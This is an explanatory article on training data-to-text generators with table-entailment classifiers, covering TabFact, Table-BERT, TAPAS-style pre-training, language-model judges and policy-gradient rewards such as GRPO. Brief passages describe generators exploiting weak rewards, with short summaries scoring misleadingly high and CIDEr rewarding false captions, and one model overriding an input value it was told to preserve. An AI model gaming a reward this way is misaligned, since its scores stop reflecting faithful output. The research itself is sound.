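# Training data-to-text models with entailment classifiers

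## What does it mean for a text to be entailed by its data?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic writing of natural language from structured input, such as a table, a set of facts or a database query. It is used to produce weather reports, summaries of basketball games, restaurant descriptions and short biographies. Most generators, the models that write the text, are now neural language models, which write fluently but also write things that the input does not support. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists descriptions of patient records and analyses of experimental results as uses in which readers can tolerate very little of this. One remedy is to train a second model, an entailment classifier, to judge whether the input supports a sentence, and to use its judgments to shape the generator. This remedy needs an exact definition of "support" and a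 reason to think that ordinary training does not already produce supported text.

### Restating, inferring and getting it wrong

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, use a small medal table to introduce the problem. Without its column of sports, it looks like this:

| Nation | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 | 1 | 2 |
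| Mexico | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 3 | 0 |

"Canada has got 3 gold medals" restates one cell of a medal table, so a program can check it by looking up that cell. "Canada obtained the most gold medals" does not appear in any cell, and checking it requires comparing Canada's 3 with the other values in the gold column, 2 and 1. Checking "Colombia has 4 medals in total" requires adding Colombia's medal counts.

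An older way of checking generated text extracts a subject, a relation and a value from the sentence and looks for the same triple in the data. The extractor gets (Colombia, medal, 4) from the Colombia sentence, but the 4 is a sum that doesn't appear in Colombia's row, so the check rejects a correct sentence. The extractor gets nothing from the sentence about the most gold medals.

Without the word "gold," that sentence becomes "Canada obtained the most medals," which is just as fluent but false, because Canada and Mexico have six medals each. A hurried reader who remembers that Canada won the most golds would probably miss the error.

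The data entail a sentence if it must be true whenever the data are true. The restated cell, the comparison and the sum all meet that condition, but the claim about total medals does not. Entailment can also depend on whether the table is complete. "Canada obtained the most gold medals" follows only if the table lists every nation that won gold, and would not follow from three rows of a longer table. Chen and colleagues count the sentence as entailed, so they read the table as complete.

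Researchers study the same relation between ordinary texts under the name natural language inference (NLI). Given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, the task is to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (usually labelled "neutral"). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected some 570,000 such pairs by showing crowd workers photo captions and asking them to write new ones. If the caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is entailed, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral.

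In data-to-text work, the table is the premise and the generated sentence is the hypothesis. "Canada obtained the most medals" contradicts the medal table. "Canada won its gold medals in front of a home crowd" is neutral because the table has no information about crowds. The hallucination survey makes much the same distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which the input contradicts, and extrinsic ones, which the input doesn't entail either because they add information to it.

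Entailment is looser in NLI than in logic. Bowman and colleagues told their workers to rely on the caption "and what you know about the world", and reading a table also takes some background knowledge, even if only that a gold medal is a medal. People disagree about how much of it a reader may use. When four further workers labelled a sample of the pairs, all five labels agreed in only 58% of cases, although at least three agreed in 98%. Agreement was weakest on the neutral label. Claims that can be checked by arithmetic on a medal table are much more clear-cut, but many generated sentences contain no arithmetic.

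### True, entailed, complete

Entailment relates a sentence to its data. Truth relates it to the world, and the two come apart in both directions.

*Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a true sentence that is not entailed by its data. A table about the musician Michael Dahlquist lists his dates and places of birth and death, his occupation (drummer) and his instrument. The human-written description calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". This is true, but the table names no band. The researchers told crowd workers who were comparing descriptions to count any such addition against a sentence, "even if it is true/valuable information".

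Conversely, a false text can be entailed by its data if the data contain a mistake. If Canada won two gold medals but a clerk typed 3, the data entail "Canada has got 3 gold medals", and a faithful generator will repeat the error.

Language models might not repeat such errors, because they learn many facts in training and could replace a value in the input with one they have memorised. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, using facts about Czech and Slovak topics written as triples of subject, predicate and object. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real entities of the same type, and fictional versions by swapping in invented ones. Nine open-weight models put the triples into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language of eastern Germany. Another language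 model, Kimi K3, scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the triples, with instructions to ignore plausibility.

In one example of the failure the researchers were looking for, Llama 4 Scout was given a triple that dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 and was told to preserve every value, but it wrote 1620, the correct year. The triple entails the false date, not the true one that the model wrote.

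Such cases hardly changed the average. On the 912 items that existed in all three versions, counterfactual input lowered the faithfulness score by 0.049 points and fictional input by 0.030. Model size mattered far more, with large models averaging 4.94 on factual input and small ones 3.80. Part of the 0.049-point drop may also come from the judge. Compared with human annotators, Kimi K3 scored factual items 0.35 points too high and counterfactual ones only 0.16 too high, a difference several times larger than the drop itself. A second judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, gave a counterfactual drop of 0.177, but it agreed much less well with human labels on a held-out sample (a weighted kappa of 0.350, against 0.711 for Kimi K3, where 1 is perfect agreement).

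"Not believing the input" also overstates what happened, because many false inputs must have gone unnoticed. When Kochelka and colleagues asked each model to label the inputs as factual, counterfactual or fictional, the best was right 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. Sorting the texts by the model's own label gets closer to belief. The large models scored 4.94 on inputs they labelled factual and 4.92 on inputs they labelled counterfactual. The small models' combined score dropped clearly, from 3.88 to 3.44, but two of the three did better on the inputs they labelled counterfactual. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and the task was to restate facts, with no inference over a table. Within those limits, a clash with memorised facts looks like a minor source of unfaithful text.

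A text can be entailed by its data without being complete. "Canada has got 3 gold medals" is entailed, but it leaves out eight of the table's nine medal counts. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, define an accurate text as one that mentions all and only the input facts, and they test for "all" and "only" by running NLI in opposite directions. In their example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside, and the generated sentence is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." With the facts as premise and the sentence as hypothesis, the check fails because the facts do not mention kids. With the sentence as premise and each fact as hypothesis, the riverside fact passes but the pub fact fails, so the sentence also has an omission.

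Whether an omission is an error depends on the task. Dušek and Kasner use the two-way test for tasks in which the text should cover every fact. When the generator is supposed to choose which facts to mention, as with most large tables, they recommend checking only for hallucinations, or checking coverage against the chosen facts. Entailment by the data is then the only requirement that applies to every sentence, and a sentence can meet it without being worth including.

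### What maximum-likelihood training rewards

The standard way to train a generator starts from a collection of tables, each paired with a sentence that a person wrote about it, the reference. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sentence. For a sentence $Y$ of $n$ words and a table $T$:

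$$p(Y \mid T) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(y_k \mid y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}, T)$$

Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the generator to make the references as probable as possible. In practice, it uses logarithms, which turn the product of word probabilities into a sum, so each word of the reference adds its own term to the score.

That sum treats all words alike. Suppose the reference is "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico", and a generator splits its probability evenly between "obtained" and "won" at the second word. Its log-likelihood is lower by log 2, about 0.69, than that of a generator that is certain of "obtained". A generator that instead splits its probability evenly between "1" and "2" at the third word loses the same amount. Yet when we sample text from them, the first generator uses a harmless synonym half the time, while the second states a falsehood half the time. Stiennon, Ouyang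 and colleagues (2020) made this complaint about summarisation in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they noted that the maximum-likelihood objective does not distinguish an important error, such as a made-up fact, from an unimportant one, such as the choice among synonyms.

If every reference were entailed by its data, a generator that matched the distribution of references exactly would give false sentences zero probability. Real generators match it only approximately, and the training objective puts no extra weight on getting the numbers right.

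The usual fluency scores share this weakness. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts reference text. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per word, and lower is better. In an eleven-word sentence, the average length in the dataset that Chen and colleagues built, halving the probability of the one word that carries the number raises perplexity by about 6.5%, the same as halving the probability of "the".

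BLEU, a metric from machine translation, compares a generated text with one or more references. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes the calculation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU takes the fraction of the generated text's runs that also occur in a reference, counting a repeated run no more times than it appears there. It then takes the geometric mean of the four fractions and lowers the result if the generated text is too short.

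The medal table shows what this can do to a single sentence. Keep the same reference and score the false candidate "Canada obtained 1 less gold medal than Mexico". Seven of its eight words match, five of its seven pairs, three of its six triples and one of its five runs of four:

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{7} \cdot \tfrac{3}{6} \cdot \tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} = 0.5$$

The true candidate "Mexico won one gold medal fewer than Canada" shares five words and one two-word sequence with the reference but no three-word sequence, so its BLEU score is 0. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where extremes like these average out, but the score still measures only word overlap and doesn't check the text against the table.

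### References that diverge from the table

The references in the examples so far were entailed by their data, but many references are not. Dhingra and colleagues examined WikiBio, a large, automatically assembled dataset that pairs tables from Wikipedia biographies with text that comes from the same articles but was not written from the tables. Three workers judged each sampled pair, and by majority vote only 38% of the references were entailed; the other 62% contained extra information, as the Silkworm sentence does. The 38% figure is imprecise because agreement among the workers was only fair (a kappa of 0.30), partly because they differed over what one can reasonably infer from a table. Side-by-side comparisons also support the general finding, since workers rated the references below the output of the best neural generator in the study.

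Maximum-likelihood training on such pairs can teach the generator to write text that its input doesn't entail. For Dahlquist's table, it raises the probability of "Silkworm", a word the generator cannot derive from its input. From many such examples, the generator can learn to follow "was a drummer in" with a band's name. If it invents a band for the next drummer, it is then imitating the references well.

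Divergent references distort evaluation in the same way. Dhingra and colleagues scored three candidate descriptions of Dahlquist against the Silkworm reference. The one that falsely put him in "the California band Grateful Dead" got the highest BLEU, 0.79, because its form was closest to the reference's. "Was a drummer from Seattle, Washington", which they considered the best of the three, got 0.73, and "was a drummer" got 0.71.

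Discarding every reference that is not entailed would not entirely solve the problem either. The entailed references in WikiBio tended to leave out much of the table, and BLEU scores against them penalised systems that reported more of it, while human raters did not. A generator trained only on those references would presumably learn to produce short texts.

Chen and colleagues avoided divergence in their dataset, LogicNLG, by using as references only sentences that annotators had written to follow from the table. They still describe maximum likelihood as "a fluency-driven objective", inconsistent with the goal of logical consistency. Cleaner references remove the incentive to invent a band for a drummer, but they don't change the penalty for a wrong medal count, because the objective scores only the words of the reference and never tests whether the generator's own sentences follow from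 the table.

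## How is a classifier taught to judge a sentence against a table?

An entailment classifier takes a table and a sentence and returns the probability that the table entails the sentence, a test that maximum-likelihood training leaves out. To learn this, the classifier needs examples of both true and false sentences. The reference sentences used to train generators are a poor source of false examples because people meant them to be true.

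The training examples usually come from *TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which pairs 16,573 Wikipedia tables with 118,275 statements. Each statement is labelled as entailed or refuted by its table.

### True statements and their false twins

The tables average 14 rows and five or six columns. Crowd workers first wrote true statements about them through two channels. In the simple channel, they earned $0.45 for five statements, each describing a single row in words close to those in the cells. In the complex channel, they earned $0.75 for five statements that drew on several rows, for instance by counting, averaging or finding a maximum, and that rephrased the table more freely. The finished dataset has 50,244 statements from the simple channel and 68,031 from the complex one.

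Workers then produced the false statements by rewriting true ones. One table of elections to the US House of Representatives lists John E. Moss and Phillip Burton as re-elected and George Paul Miller as having lost renomination. In one true statement, Moss and Burton were both re-elected, and the false version differs only in naming Miller instead of Burton. Workers had to keep the style and length of the original, and they could not simply add "not" or "never".

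These rules exist because people who invent falsehoods from scratch tend to leave traces, such as extra negations or a different sentence length. A classifier can learn these traces and score well without using the table. Chen and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier on the statements alone. It got 50.5% of the test set right, about as good as guessing. Without that check, a high score on TabFact could mean that the classifier recognises how false statements are worded, and a generator trained on its outputs would learn to write sentences that sound true, whether or not they match the table.

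The dataset has no "neutral" label. Workers agreed poorly on which statements were neutral and easily confused them with refuted ones, much as Bowman and colleagues had found agreement weakest on that label. The two remaining labels are fairly reliable. After a filtering round that removed about 18% of the entailed statements and 27% of the refuted ones, five workers relabelled each of 1,000 statements, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.75. This measure corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

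$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

With two equally common labels, $p_e$ is 0.5, so a kappa of 0.75 means that two workers picked at random agree on about 87.5% of statements.

TabFact's labels are cleaner, but they don't include one for sentences that the table neither supports nor contradicts. Given a sentence of this kind, such as "Canada won its gold medals in front of a home crowd", a classifier trained on TabFact still has to return a probability, and its training doesn't determine what that probability should be.

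### Table-BERT

Chen and colleagues trained two different classifiers on TabFact. One of them, Table-BERT, treats the task as ordinary NLI, with the table rewritten as text and used as the premise. It builds on BERT, a language model already trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

BERT accepts only a limited length of text, so the first step is to shrink the table. A program matches words in the statement to cells in the table and keeps only the columns that contain a match. The second step, linearisation, turns the remaining columns into a string of words. Table-BERT does this with a template. If the nation and gold columns of the medal table are kept, the string begins "row one's nation is Canada; the gold is 3" and continues with Mexico and Colombia.

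BERT then reads the string together with the statement and represents the pair as a list of 768 numbers. A small neural network turns these into a probability $p$ that the table entails the statement. The training objective is binary cross-entropy. With $L = 1$ for an entailed statement and $L = 0$ for a refuted one, the loss on one example is

$$-\left[\,L \log p + (1-L)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

An entailed statement that gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training adjusts both BERT and the small network to reduce the average loss. After training, the classifier labels a statement "entailed" whenever $p$ is above 0.5.

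The choice of linearisation had a large effect on accuracy. When Chen and colleagues joined the cells without connecting words, accuracy on the full test set was 50.4%, no better than with the table hidden. A template that went down the columns reached 57.0% at best, and one that went along the rows reached 65.1%. They argue that BERT could use a table only when it looked something like prose, because BERT had learned only from natural language.

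### The Latent Program Algorithm

The other classifier, the Latent Program Algorithm, translates the statement into a logical form, a program that returns true or false when run on the table. The programs are "latent" because TabFact includes each statement's label but not the calculation that leads to it, so the algorithm has to search for one.

To judge "Canada obtained more gold medals than Mexico", the algorithm first matches "Canada" and "Mexico" to cells in the nation column, a step called entity linking. Trigger words then narrow down a list of about 50 functions, such as count, average, maximum and filter. Here "more" brings in the function that tests whether one number is greater than another. The search combines the functions one step at a time and stores each intermediate result for later steps. One resulting program selects Canada's row, reads 3 from the gold column, does the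 same for Mexico to get 2, and tests whether 3 is greater than 2. The algorithm keeps a program if it ends in true or false and has used everything that was linked. The search stops once it has more than 50 programs or the programs exceed seven steps. It took about 2.5 seconds per statement.

The search also returns many wrong programs. One might compare the two countries' bronze medals, where Canada's 2 is also more than Mexico's 1. Another might compare silver medals and return false. In the last step, a ranking model scores how well each program fits the wording of the statement, and the output of the best-scoring program becomes the verdict. Because there are no correct programs to learn from, the ranking model is trained on the labels. Every program whose output agrees with the label counts as a good match and every other program as a bad one, so the bronze comparison counts as a good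 match even though the statement is about gold.

On the full test set, Table-BERT judged 65.1% of the statements correctly and the Latent Program Algorithm 65.3%. Table-BERT got 79.1% of the simple statements right but only 58.2% of the complex ones, not far above guessing. Chen and colleagues measured human performance on a separate small test set of about 2,000 statements. The majority vote of five people was correct for 92.1% of these statements, compared with 68.1% for Table-BERT and 68.9% for the Latent Program Algorithm.

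Many of the Latent Program Algorithm's correct verdicts came from wrong programs. Chen and colleagues checked 100 statements by hand and found that entity linking was fully correct for only 58% of them. Where it was correct, the search had found the true program 51% of the time, so the true program was available for just under 30% of statements. A wrong program can still return the right label, since there are only two labels, and Chen and colleagues call such programs spurious. If the ranking model had picked the true program whenever it was available, and the other 70% of verdicts had been coin flips, accuracy would have been about 65%, which is what the algorithm scored. Chen and colleagues think the ranking model picked the true program much less often than that, so spurious programs like the bronze comparison must account for a large share of the correct verdicts.

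Table-BERT produces no program to inspect, and it was also inconsistent, since it could misjudge easy statements and get hard ones right. In a sample of 200 statements, the Latent Program Algorithm did better than Table-BERT on counts and superlatives. Table-BERT did much better on statements that needed an inference from language, where the algorithm was barely above chance. For example, none of the algorithm's functions can work out from the tennis score "7-5, 6-4" how many sets a player won.

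### Practice before TabFact

Most of the later progress came from the approach behind Table-BERT, in which a neural network takes the table and the sentence as input and directly predicts whether the table supports the sentence. Researchers improved it mainly by training the network on other table data before training it on TabFact.

*TAPAS* (2020) adapted BERT to answer questions about tables. Its input marks each word of the table with its row and column and, in numeric columns, with the rank of the value, so the network doesn't have to work out from a long string that Canada's 3 is the highest number of golds. Removing one component at a time showed that pre-training on tables and the row and column markings contributed most.

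Eisenschlos, Krichene and Müller (2020), in *Understanding tables with intermediate pre-training*, turned TAPAS into an entailment classifier. Trained directly on TabFact, it reached 69.9% accuracy on the full test set. They then added an intermediate training stage using millions of automatically generated statements. Some were Wikipedia sentences with one name swapped for another from the same column, so that "Greg Norman is Australian" became "Billy Mayfair is Australian". Others came from a small grammar, such as "The sum of Earnings when Country is Australia is 2,909,311". A program could calculate whether these were true.

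The swapped sentences were not always false, as they were meant to be. In a check of 100 examples, 82% were false according to the table when the program could compare a related cell in the two rows, but only 22% were when it could not. Even the less reliable sentences improved accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78.5% with both kinds of practice, and to 81.0% with a larger version of the model.

Eisenschlos and colleagues also checked for guessing by training each version of the smaller model nine times with different random starting points. The nine runs all reached the right verdict on only 24.2% of statements without the extra stage, and on 55.5% with it. A typical run with the extra stage was right on about 78% of statements, so nearly three in ten of its correct verdicts were on statements that at least one other run got wrong.

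In *TAPEX*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) first trained BART, a language model that can read and write text, to imitate a database program. BART received a table and a query in the database language SQL, and had to produce the result that the program would return. After up to five million such queries, they trained it as a classifier on TabFact, and it reached 84.2% on the full test set, compared with 80.8% for BART without the queries. In *REASTAP*, Zhao, Nan and colleagues (2022) replaced most of the queries with questions in near-natural English that required seven kinds of reasoning, including counting and comparing dates, and reached 84.7%.

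Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *PASTA*, generated true sentences about tables, blanked out the words that expressed an operation, such as "more" or "the sum of", and trained a model to fill them in. The resulting classifier reached 89.3% accuracy on the full test set and came within 1.5 points of human accuracy on the small one.

Accuracy on TabFact in per cent, by test set:

| Classifier | Source | Full | Simple | Complex | Small |
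|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, table hidden | Chen and colleagues | 50.5 | 51.0 | 50.1 | 50.4 |
| Table-BERT | Chen and colleagues | 65.1 | 79.1 | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| Latent Program Algorithm | Chen and colleagues | 65.3 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 68.9 |
| TAPAS with extra practice | Eisenschlos and colleagues | 81.0 | 92.3 | 75.6 | 83.9 |
| TAPEX | Liu and colleagues | 84.2 | 93.9 | 79.6 | 85.9 |
| ReasTAP | Zhao and colleagues | 84.7 | 94.1 | 80.1 | 86.2 |
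| PASTA | Gu and colleagues | 89.3 | 96.7 | 85.6 | 90.6 |
| People | Chen and colleagues | – | – | – | 92.1 |

About two thirds of the statements in the full test set are complex, and accuracy on these is the most relevant score for generators that compare, count and add. TAPEX scored 79.6% on them, so it still got about one in five wrong.

Practice with tables accounts for only part of the improvement. DeBERTaV3, the general language model that PASTA builds on, reached 86.2% on the full test set without it, already better than TAPEX and ReasTAP. The practice added about three points. PASTA's remaining errors involved somewhat larger tables than average, and statements with several operations made up 16.5% of the errors, compared with 11.3% of the test set.

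All of these figures measure performance on statements that people wrote, including false ones they made by careful editing. The figures don't measure how well the same classifiers judge sentences written by a generator.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can judge a statement without any training on TabFact. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave several models a table, a statement and a one-line instruction to verify the claim. On the complex test set, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B got 64.1% right when it had to answer immediately, well below the TAPAS classifier of 2020. Its accuracy rose to 84.5% when it reasoned step by step first. It reached 86.4% when it could query the table in SQL and 85.9% when it could write Python code, roughly matching PASTA. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the same pattern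 on a random sample of 400 statements, with 73.2% for immediate answers, 87.8% for step-by-step reasoning, 90.0% with SQL and 90.2% with Python.

Tools did not help every model. Gemma3-27B did better by reasoning in words (78.3%) than with SQL (76.3%) or Python (73.6%).

Reasoning also changed which mistakes Qwen3-32B made. When it answered without reasoning first, it accepted 2,430 of the 4,303 false statements, or 56%, and failed to accept 10% of the true ones. With step-by-step reasoning, false acceptance fell to 10% and false rejection rose to 15%. Overall accuracy does not show this difference, which becomes important when the verdicts are used to train a generator.

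Part of the remaining error comes from the scoring. Du and colleagues let the models answer that there was not enough information, which always counted as wrong because TabFact does not have that option. If the task is only to decide whether the table entails a sentence, this answer is correct for a false statement. Counting it as correct in those cases raises the accuracy of step-by-step reasoning from 84.5% to 87.3%.

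*CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures for a newer model. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, judged 94.7% of TabFact statements correctly when simply asked for a verdict. In the paper's own method, a model reasons about both the statement and an altered version of it, then reconciles the two lines of evidence. The best variant raised GPT-5-mini's score to 96.7%. DeepSeek-R1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to reason, scored 91.8% with a plain request, compared with 83.4% for the much larger Llama 3.3-70B. This fits the finding that working through the table matters more than model size.

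Pan and colleagues report one TabFact score for each model and method, without separating simple and complex statements. Researchers normally test prompting methods like these on the small test set. If these scores also come from that set, GPT-5-mini has passed the human score of 92.1%. Scores above that level are hard to interpret, because some of the 8% of statements on which people disagreed with the official labels are presumably ambiguous or mislabelled.

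### Facts as plain sentences

Dušek and Kasner did not train on tables. Their two-way check, described earlier, uses an NLI model trained only on pairs of ordinary texts, so they first convert the data into sentences. Each fact in the data has a subject, a predicate and an object. A short template for the predicate "area" turns (Blue Spice, area, riverside) into "Blue Spice is located in the riverside." If a predicate has no template of its own, they use a general one, which would give "The area of Blue Spice is riverside."

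The check tests for omissions one fact at a time, so it can identify which facts are missing. In each test, the NLI model gives probabilities for contradiction, neutral and entailment, and the test passes if entailment is the most probable. The lowest entailment probability across all the tests serves as a confidence score for the text.

In the earlier example about bringing kids to Blue Spice, the model correctly judged that the sentence did not entail the pub fact, giving entailment a probability of 0.04. But it gave contradiction a probability of 0.87, even though a sentence that just doesn't mention a pub should be neutral towards that fact. The model may have learned that places for children are not pubs, in which case it again reached the right result for a doubtful reason.

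Dušek and Kasner tested the check on WebNLG, which has facts about a wide range of entities, and E2E, which has facts about restaurants. On 2,230 generated texts from WebNLG, the check agreed with human ratings 77.5% of the time on whether a text was accurate. On 13,230 texts from E2E, it agreed 93.3% of the time with a script written by hand for that dataset. When it also had to identify the type of error (omission, unsupported content or both), it agreed with the script 91.1% of the time.

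When the check disagreed with WebNLG's human raters or the E2E script, it was often right. Dušek and Kasner examined 100 disagreements from each dataset and judged the check correct in 42 cases on WebNLG and 45 on E2E. Some of the human raters had marked down accurate texts for being clumsy, and the E2E script did not recognise "for all the family" as meaning family-friendly. If the WebNLG sample is typical, correcting those ratings would raise the check's accuracy there to about 87%, though this estimate leaves out any texts on which the check and the raters made the same mistake.

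Clumsy templates caused many of the real errors. The nationality template, taken from the training data, was "[subject] was [object]", which works for "French" but not for "United States". The check also flagged "adult only" as unsupported for a restaurant listed as not family-friendly. Varied wording was a bigger problem. The check agreed with expert labels on 97.8% of 400 outputs from one restaurant-description system, but on only 70.0% of 200 descriptions written by people.

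The texts in WebNLG and E2E are meant to restate the given facts. Checking a sentence that compares entries in a table is harder. The medal table would become nine sentences such as "The gold of Canada is 3", and the NLI model would have to compare three of them to accept "Canada obtained the most gold medals". Dušek and Kasner did not test this kind of inference. Table-BERT's tables were also converted to text with templates, and even after training on more than 90,000 TabFact statements, it classified only 58% of the complex ones correctly.

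## How can a verdict on a finished sentence change the model that wrote it?

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. Training uses them to adjust the parameters and lower the loss. This works for maximum-likelihood training because the probability of a reference sentence changes smoothly with the generator's parameters. A classifier's verdict on a generated sentence doesn't change smoothly, because the generator has to choose specific words before the classifier can judge them. Suppose the generator gives "gold" a probability of 0.50 after "Canada obtained the most" and then picks it. A small parameter change that raises the probability to 0.51 will nearly always leave the word unchanged, and so the verdict too. The derivative of the verdict is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined where the chosen word changes.

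### Rewarding sampled sentences

The average verdict over all the sentences that the generator could write does change smoothly, because the parameters determine how likely each sentence is. Let $r(Y,T)$ be the reward for a sentence $Y$ about a table $T$, for example 1 if the classifier accepts the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. With $\theta$ for the generator's parameters, the expected reward is

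$$J(\theta) = \sum_{Y} p_\theta(Y \mid T)\, r(Y,T)$$

The reward for any particular sentence is fixed, so only its probability depends on $\theta$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is also an average over generated sentences:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{Y} p_\theta(Y \mid T)\, r(Y,T)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(Y \mid T) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(Y,T)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(Y \mid T)\,\big]$$

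The gradient of the expected score is a sum over every possible sentence, which is too large to compute, but a few sampled sentences give an unbiased estimate. This gradient is called the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm that uses it. The generator writes a sentence, the classifier scores it, and the update raises the log-probability of the sentence's words in proportion to the score. The update doesn't require differentiating through the classifier, so the score could also come from a human rater or a program.

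Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise in these estimates. Their average stays the same because the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, so the gradient of that sum is zero. For example, suppose "gold" (which leads to a true sentence) and "medals" (which leads to a false one) are equally likely after "Canada obtained the most", and a single parameter $z$ controls the choice between them, with $p(\text{gold}) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The correct gradient is 0.25. Without a baseline, sampling "gold" gives an estimate of 0.5 and sampling "medals" gives 0, which average to 0.25. With $b = 0.5$, either sample gives exactly 0.25.

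Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, takes its baseline from a group of outputs for the same input. An older method, PPO, needs an additional network to estimate it. GRPO samples $G$ sentences for one table and converts each reward into an advantage. With $\bar{r}$ for the average of the $G$ rewards and $d$ for their standard deviation, sentence $i$ gets

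$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{d}$$

The generator usually makes several updates from one batch of samples, so GRPO also limits how far each sentence can move. Written for whole sentences, the quantity it maximises is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad s_i = \frac{p_\theta(Y_i \mid T)}{p_{\text{old}}(Y_i \mid T)}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the generator that wrote the samples. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a sentence with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once it is 20% more probable than when the generator wrote it. Some versions calculate the ratio word by word, as *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does, while *TableGPT-R1* (2025), which trains a model to reason about tables, uses one length-adjusted ratio per response. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the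 starting model's probabilities.

### Four sentences about medals

Suppose a generator writes four sentences about the medal table, two true and two false, and the classifier judges all of them correctly. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5.

| Generated sentence | Entailed? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada obtained the most gold medals | yes | 1 | +1 |
| Colombia has 4 medals in total | yes | 1 | +1 |
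| Canada obtained the most medals | no | 0 | −1 |
| Mexico has 4 medals in total | no | 0 | −1 |

Every word in a sentence gets that sentence's advantage. The two sentences about Canada both begin with "Canada obtained the most", so the +1 and the −1 cancel exactly for those four words in the basic policy gradient. The update then makes "gold" more likely as the fifth word and "medals" less likely, and this is the word that makes one sentence true and the other false.

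Usually the update also penalizes words that were correct. In "Mexico has 4 medals in total", only the number is wrong, but the update also makes the generator less likely to begin a sentence with "Mexico". True sentences about Mexico in other samples have to offset this, so the method needs many samples.

A group provides no training signal if all its verdicts are the same, because every reward then equals the mean. With four samples per group, this happens in one group in eight if the generator is right half the time, and in about two groups in three if it is right 90% of the time. *Reasoning Curriculum* trains only on groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

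Using the classifier's probability as the reward avoids exact ties, but it can exaggerate tiny differences. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, subtracting their mean and dividing by their small standard deviation gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 again. The generator is then updated as strongly for a difference that may be classifier noise as for the difference between a true sentence and a false one.

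### From video captions to WebNLG

Entailment rewards go back at least to *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2017). Researchers were already using reinforcement learning to raise CIDEr, a score for how well a caption's phrases match those in human captions. Like BLEU, CIDEr can be high for a false sentence. During training, "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" scored 192.5 for a video of a man and a woman swimming.

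Pasunuru and Bansal used an NLI classifier, trained on Bowman and colleagues' caption pairs, to correct the score. The classifier took the human captions as premises and the generated caption as the hypothesis. If the highest entailment probability was below 0.33, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the CIDEr reward. The whale caption had an entailment probability of 0.02. To keep the captions readable, they trained on a weighted mix of this reward and maximum likelihood.

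People compared 250 captions from this model with captions from a model trained on CIDEr alone. They found the entailment-corrected caption more relevant to the video in 18.4% of cases and the CIDEr-only caption more relevant in 11.6%, with no difference in 70%. Readability was the same. Training with BLEU as the reward raised BLEU scores, but human judges rated the captions below those from maximum-likelihood training.

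A year later, Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, used the entailment score as a separate reward. The premise was again a human-written reference, in this case a summary, rather than the news article. They argued that if the article entails the reference and the reference entails a generated sentence, the article also entails the sentence. Using the full article as the premise worked less well, probably because the classifier had learned from short texts. Very short sentences got misleadingly high scores, so Pasunuru and Bansal multiplied the reward by the length of the generated summary divided by the length of the reference.

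This shortcut causes problems with tables. The reference "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" does not entail "Colombia has 4 medals in total", so the reward penalises a true sentence for stating a different fact. The argument also fails whenever the reference contains information that isn't in the table. For example, a description that names Silkworm follows from Michael Dahlquist's reference, so the reward would encourage it even though it doesn't follow from his table.

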